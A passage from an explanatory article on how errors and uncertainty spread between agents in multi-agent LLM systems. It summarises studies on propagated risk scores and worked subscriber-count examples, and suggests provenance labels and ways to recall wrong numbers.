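The last factor appears once for each input, and acceptance is how much the agent says it relied on that input. In one case, the question is how many hours each of four painters works if they all work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks. The correct answer is 189. Three agents answer, and a fourth, the summariser, combines their work.

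| Agent | Answer | Estimated risk | Summariser's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths agent | 47.25 | 20% | 90% |
| Science agent | 47.25 | 30% | 90% |
| Code agent | 189 | 5% | 30% |

The summariser chooses 47.25 and estimates its own risk at 10%. The rule gives a combined risk of 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985, or 47%, which is a much better warning.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic, medical and programming questions, mostly with four agents and models of modest size. For answers partway through a job, AUROC was on average 6.1% higher than with the agents' own estimates. The score for rejecting the most doubtful answers first improved by 47.6%, but many of the starting scores were close to zero, which makes percentage gains look large. Results varied a lot between settings. AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791 in one medical test but fell from 0.564 to 0.541 in one arithmetic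 test.

When an input was wrong, agents that reported the lowest acceptance scores for it repeated the error 5% of the time, while those that reported the highest repeated it 97.3% of the time. But the scores added little to the estimates. In the medical test above, AUROC had already reached 0.785 when the researchers assumed that agents accepted every input in full. A team without special software can therefore get much of the benefit by treating a result as at least as doubtful as the inputs it depends on.

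The rule treats errors in different inputs as independent, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be false. In the painters' case, two agents both wrongly divided by four, so the rule may count one shared error twice.

It also leaves out cases where the receiver wrongly overrides a correct answer. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, train a model on finished runs to estimate how an exchange affects the receiver's risk, with separate estimates for when the sender is right and when the sender is wrong. On average, their method raised AUROC for final answers by about 0.05 over an estimate that ignored the incoming messages. In chains of agents, carrying risk forward from all earlier steps gave an AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.631 when using only the previous agent's own risk.

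This method needs the receiver's answer, so it can't prevent an error from spreading during the job. It could help a team decide which finished jobs to recheck. Ganguly and colleagues tested it only on question answering with small models, and Liu and colleagues' method still did better in some of those settings.

Both methods start from an estimate of each agent's own risk, so neither can pass on a doubt that the agent never had.

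### Why a score alone is not enough

An agent can pass on doubt in several forms.

| Form | Example | What the next step can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "Probably 4,200 lapsed subscribers" | Take more care | People read "probably" differently, and the next writer may drop it |
| Score | "4,200, 70% confident" | Stop if the score is below a limit | It gives no reason and no alternative |
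| List of alternatives | "4,200 in the customer database, 3,600 in billing" | Compare them, or ask which is right | It contains only what the agent thought of |
| Internal signal | A set of numbers from inside the model | Feed it into another program | People can't read it, and most users have no access to it |

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether passing on a score with each answer is enough. One agent reads part of the evidence and passes on its candidate answers. The receiver never sees that evidence, but it later gets other evidence and can change the answer. With the full method, the receiver gets a probability and an internal signal for each candidate. The paper compares this with passing only the probabilities and with passing a short text summary of the original evidence. All the runs in the table used Qwen3-8B.

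| Test | Questions | Correct before the handoff | Probabilities only | Text summary | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no, from a passage) | 1,000 | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several facts) | 480 | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 314 | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (open questions, several sources) | 512 | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Passing only probabilities did worst in every test. On BoolQ, receivers given only probabilities corrected 144 of the 291 wrong answers, compared with 169 for the text summary and 182 for the full method. They also turned more right answers into wrong ones (72, compared with 53 and 51). On HotpotQA, they ended up with slightly fewer correct answers than the first agent had.

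The text summary provided most of the benefit, and people can use it today. The full method needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that rent a model usually don't have, and its components don't transfer automatically from one model to another. In the main experiment, the full method had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of test and model, but it was compared with other methods of tracking uncertainty, not with text summaries.

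A confidence score can also change meaning as it passes between steps. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how uncertainty signals move between models, programs and people. It uses "propagation" for what happens when a signal reaches a new user or takes on a new form or purpose, as distinct from producing the signal, correcting it against results or making it readable. One risk it describes is that a later step treats a narrow judgement as broad evidence of reliability. In the renewal job, an agent might be 98% sure that it counted the rows correctly. If it passes on "4,200, 98% confident", the colleague will take this to mean that 4,200 people have almost certainly lapsed.

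An agent's stated confidence may not be very useful to begin with. Lin and colleagues found that it did not consistently outperform a simple baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

Scores are still useful because a program can act on them without understanding the work. A company might send every result scored below 80% to a person, along with the reason for the doubt and the main alternative. Xia and colleagues point out that later governance cannot restore a signal that one component failed to pass to the next. An auditor who reads the churn report can redo the comparison between the tables, but can't tell from the report that the agent ever had a doubt.

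### Where the 4,200 goes

Suppose the company started the year with 60,000 subscribers. Three colleagues now use the agent's number.

| Document | Calculation | With 4,200 | With 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn report | Lapsed subscribers divided by 60,000 | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Budget | $5 per lapsed subscriber for the next campaign | $21,000 | $18,000 |
| Forecast | 10% of lapsed subscribers return | 420 people | 360 people |

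The extra 600 people are a sixth of the true 3,600, so each figure is a sixth too high. All three documents depend on the same query, so their agreement is no more informative than that of three agents that read the same table, though it may reassure a finance director who compares them.

The error can change size or direction in later steps. If 360 people return, dividing by 4,200 gives a response rate of 8.6% instead of 10%, and the marketing team may conclude that the offer was weak. If the company has a rule to start a $50,000 retention programme when churn exceeds 6.5%, the wrong number triggers the whole programme. People will then discuss the programme, and few will think to ask how an agent defined "lapsed".

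### A label that stays with the number

A short label on the original number would have given each colleague a chance to catch the mistake.

| Part of the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the number counts | "4,200 people marked as lapsed in the customer database on Tuesday" |
| Unconfirmed assumption | "The customer database is the right source." |
| Main alternative | "Billing lists 3,600, all of them among the 4,200." |
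| Who can settle it | "The accounts department" |
| Record | A link to the saved query and its result |
| Used in | "Churn report, campaign budget, renewal forecast" |

Even a colleague who doesn't know which table is right can see that there are two figures and ask accounts.

The label is useless if it isn't copied along with the number. In a spreadsheet, the column heading can be "Marked as lapsed in customer database" instead of "Lapsed". Between agents, the harness can make the source and the unconfirmed assumptions required fields, and reject a number that arrives without them. This follows the confidence laundering paper, in which Shi and colleagues argue that components should be required to pass uncertainty to one another. As with handoff notes, the harness should fill in the source itself.

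People should recheck a labelled number before any step that would be expensive or hard to reverse if the number were wrong, such as approving the budget or starting the retention programme. They won't recheck it every time they use it, and they don't need to. When they do, they should compare it with another source, not just repeat the calculation.

### Recalling a wrong number

When somebody discovers that billing was right, correcting the agent's report won't correct the documents that used it. Searching the company's files for "4,200" won't find them all either, because the budget may contain only $21,000 and the forecast only 420. To find them, people need the list of uses in the label, and they have to add to it whenever they use the number. The diagrams behind the PropUQ-MAS estimates similarly record which outputs each agent used. People can follow such a record back to the source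 of an error and forward to everything the error may have affected. None of the studies above tested how well people or agents withdraw a wrong value, so the steps below are common sense, not a proven method.

| Where the number went | Correction | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Churn report | 7.0% becomes 6.0% | Tell everyone who received it, and reconsider the retention programme |
| Budget | $21,000 becomes $18,000 | Reduce any orders that the company has already placed |
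| Forecast | 420 becomes 360 | Recalculate any targets that depend on it |
| Agents' notes and memory files | Mark 4,200 as withdrawn, with the reason | Start a new session for any job that still has the old number in its context |

The correction also needs to include a definition of what the number counts. A manager who has just worked out that the mailing should have gone to 3,450 people might put that number in the churn report. But it leaves out the 150 people on the do-not-contact list, who have lapsed too, so the report needs 3,600.

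Linking documents to one shared cell saves some of this work, because a correction then reaches every linked calculation. But a new mistake spreads just as quickly, and the link can't change a PDF already sent or a decision already made. In those cases, someone still has to tell the people involved.

A team can test how well it could trace errors by picking one number from last month's budget and checking whether someone can follow it back to the original query, name the assumptions behind it, and list the other documents that would change if it were wrong.
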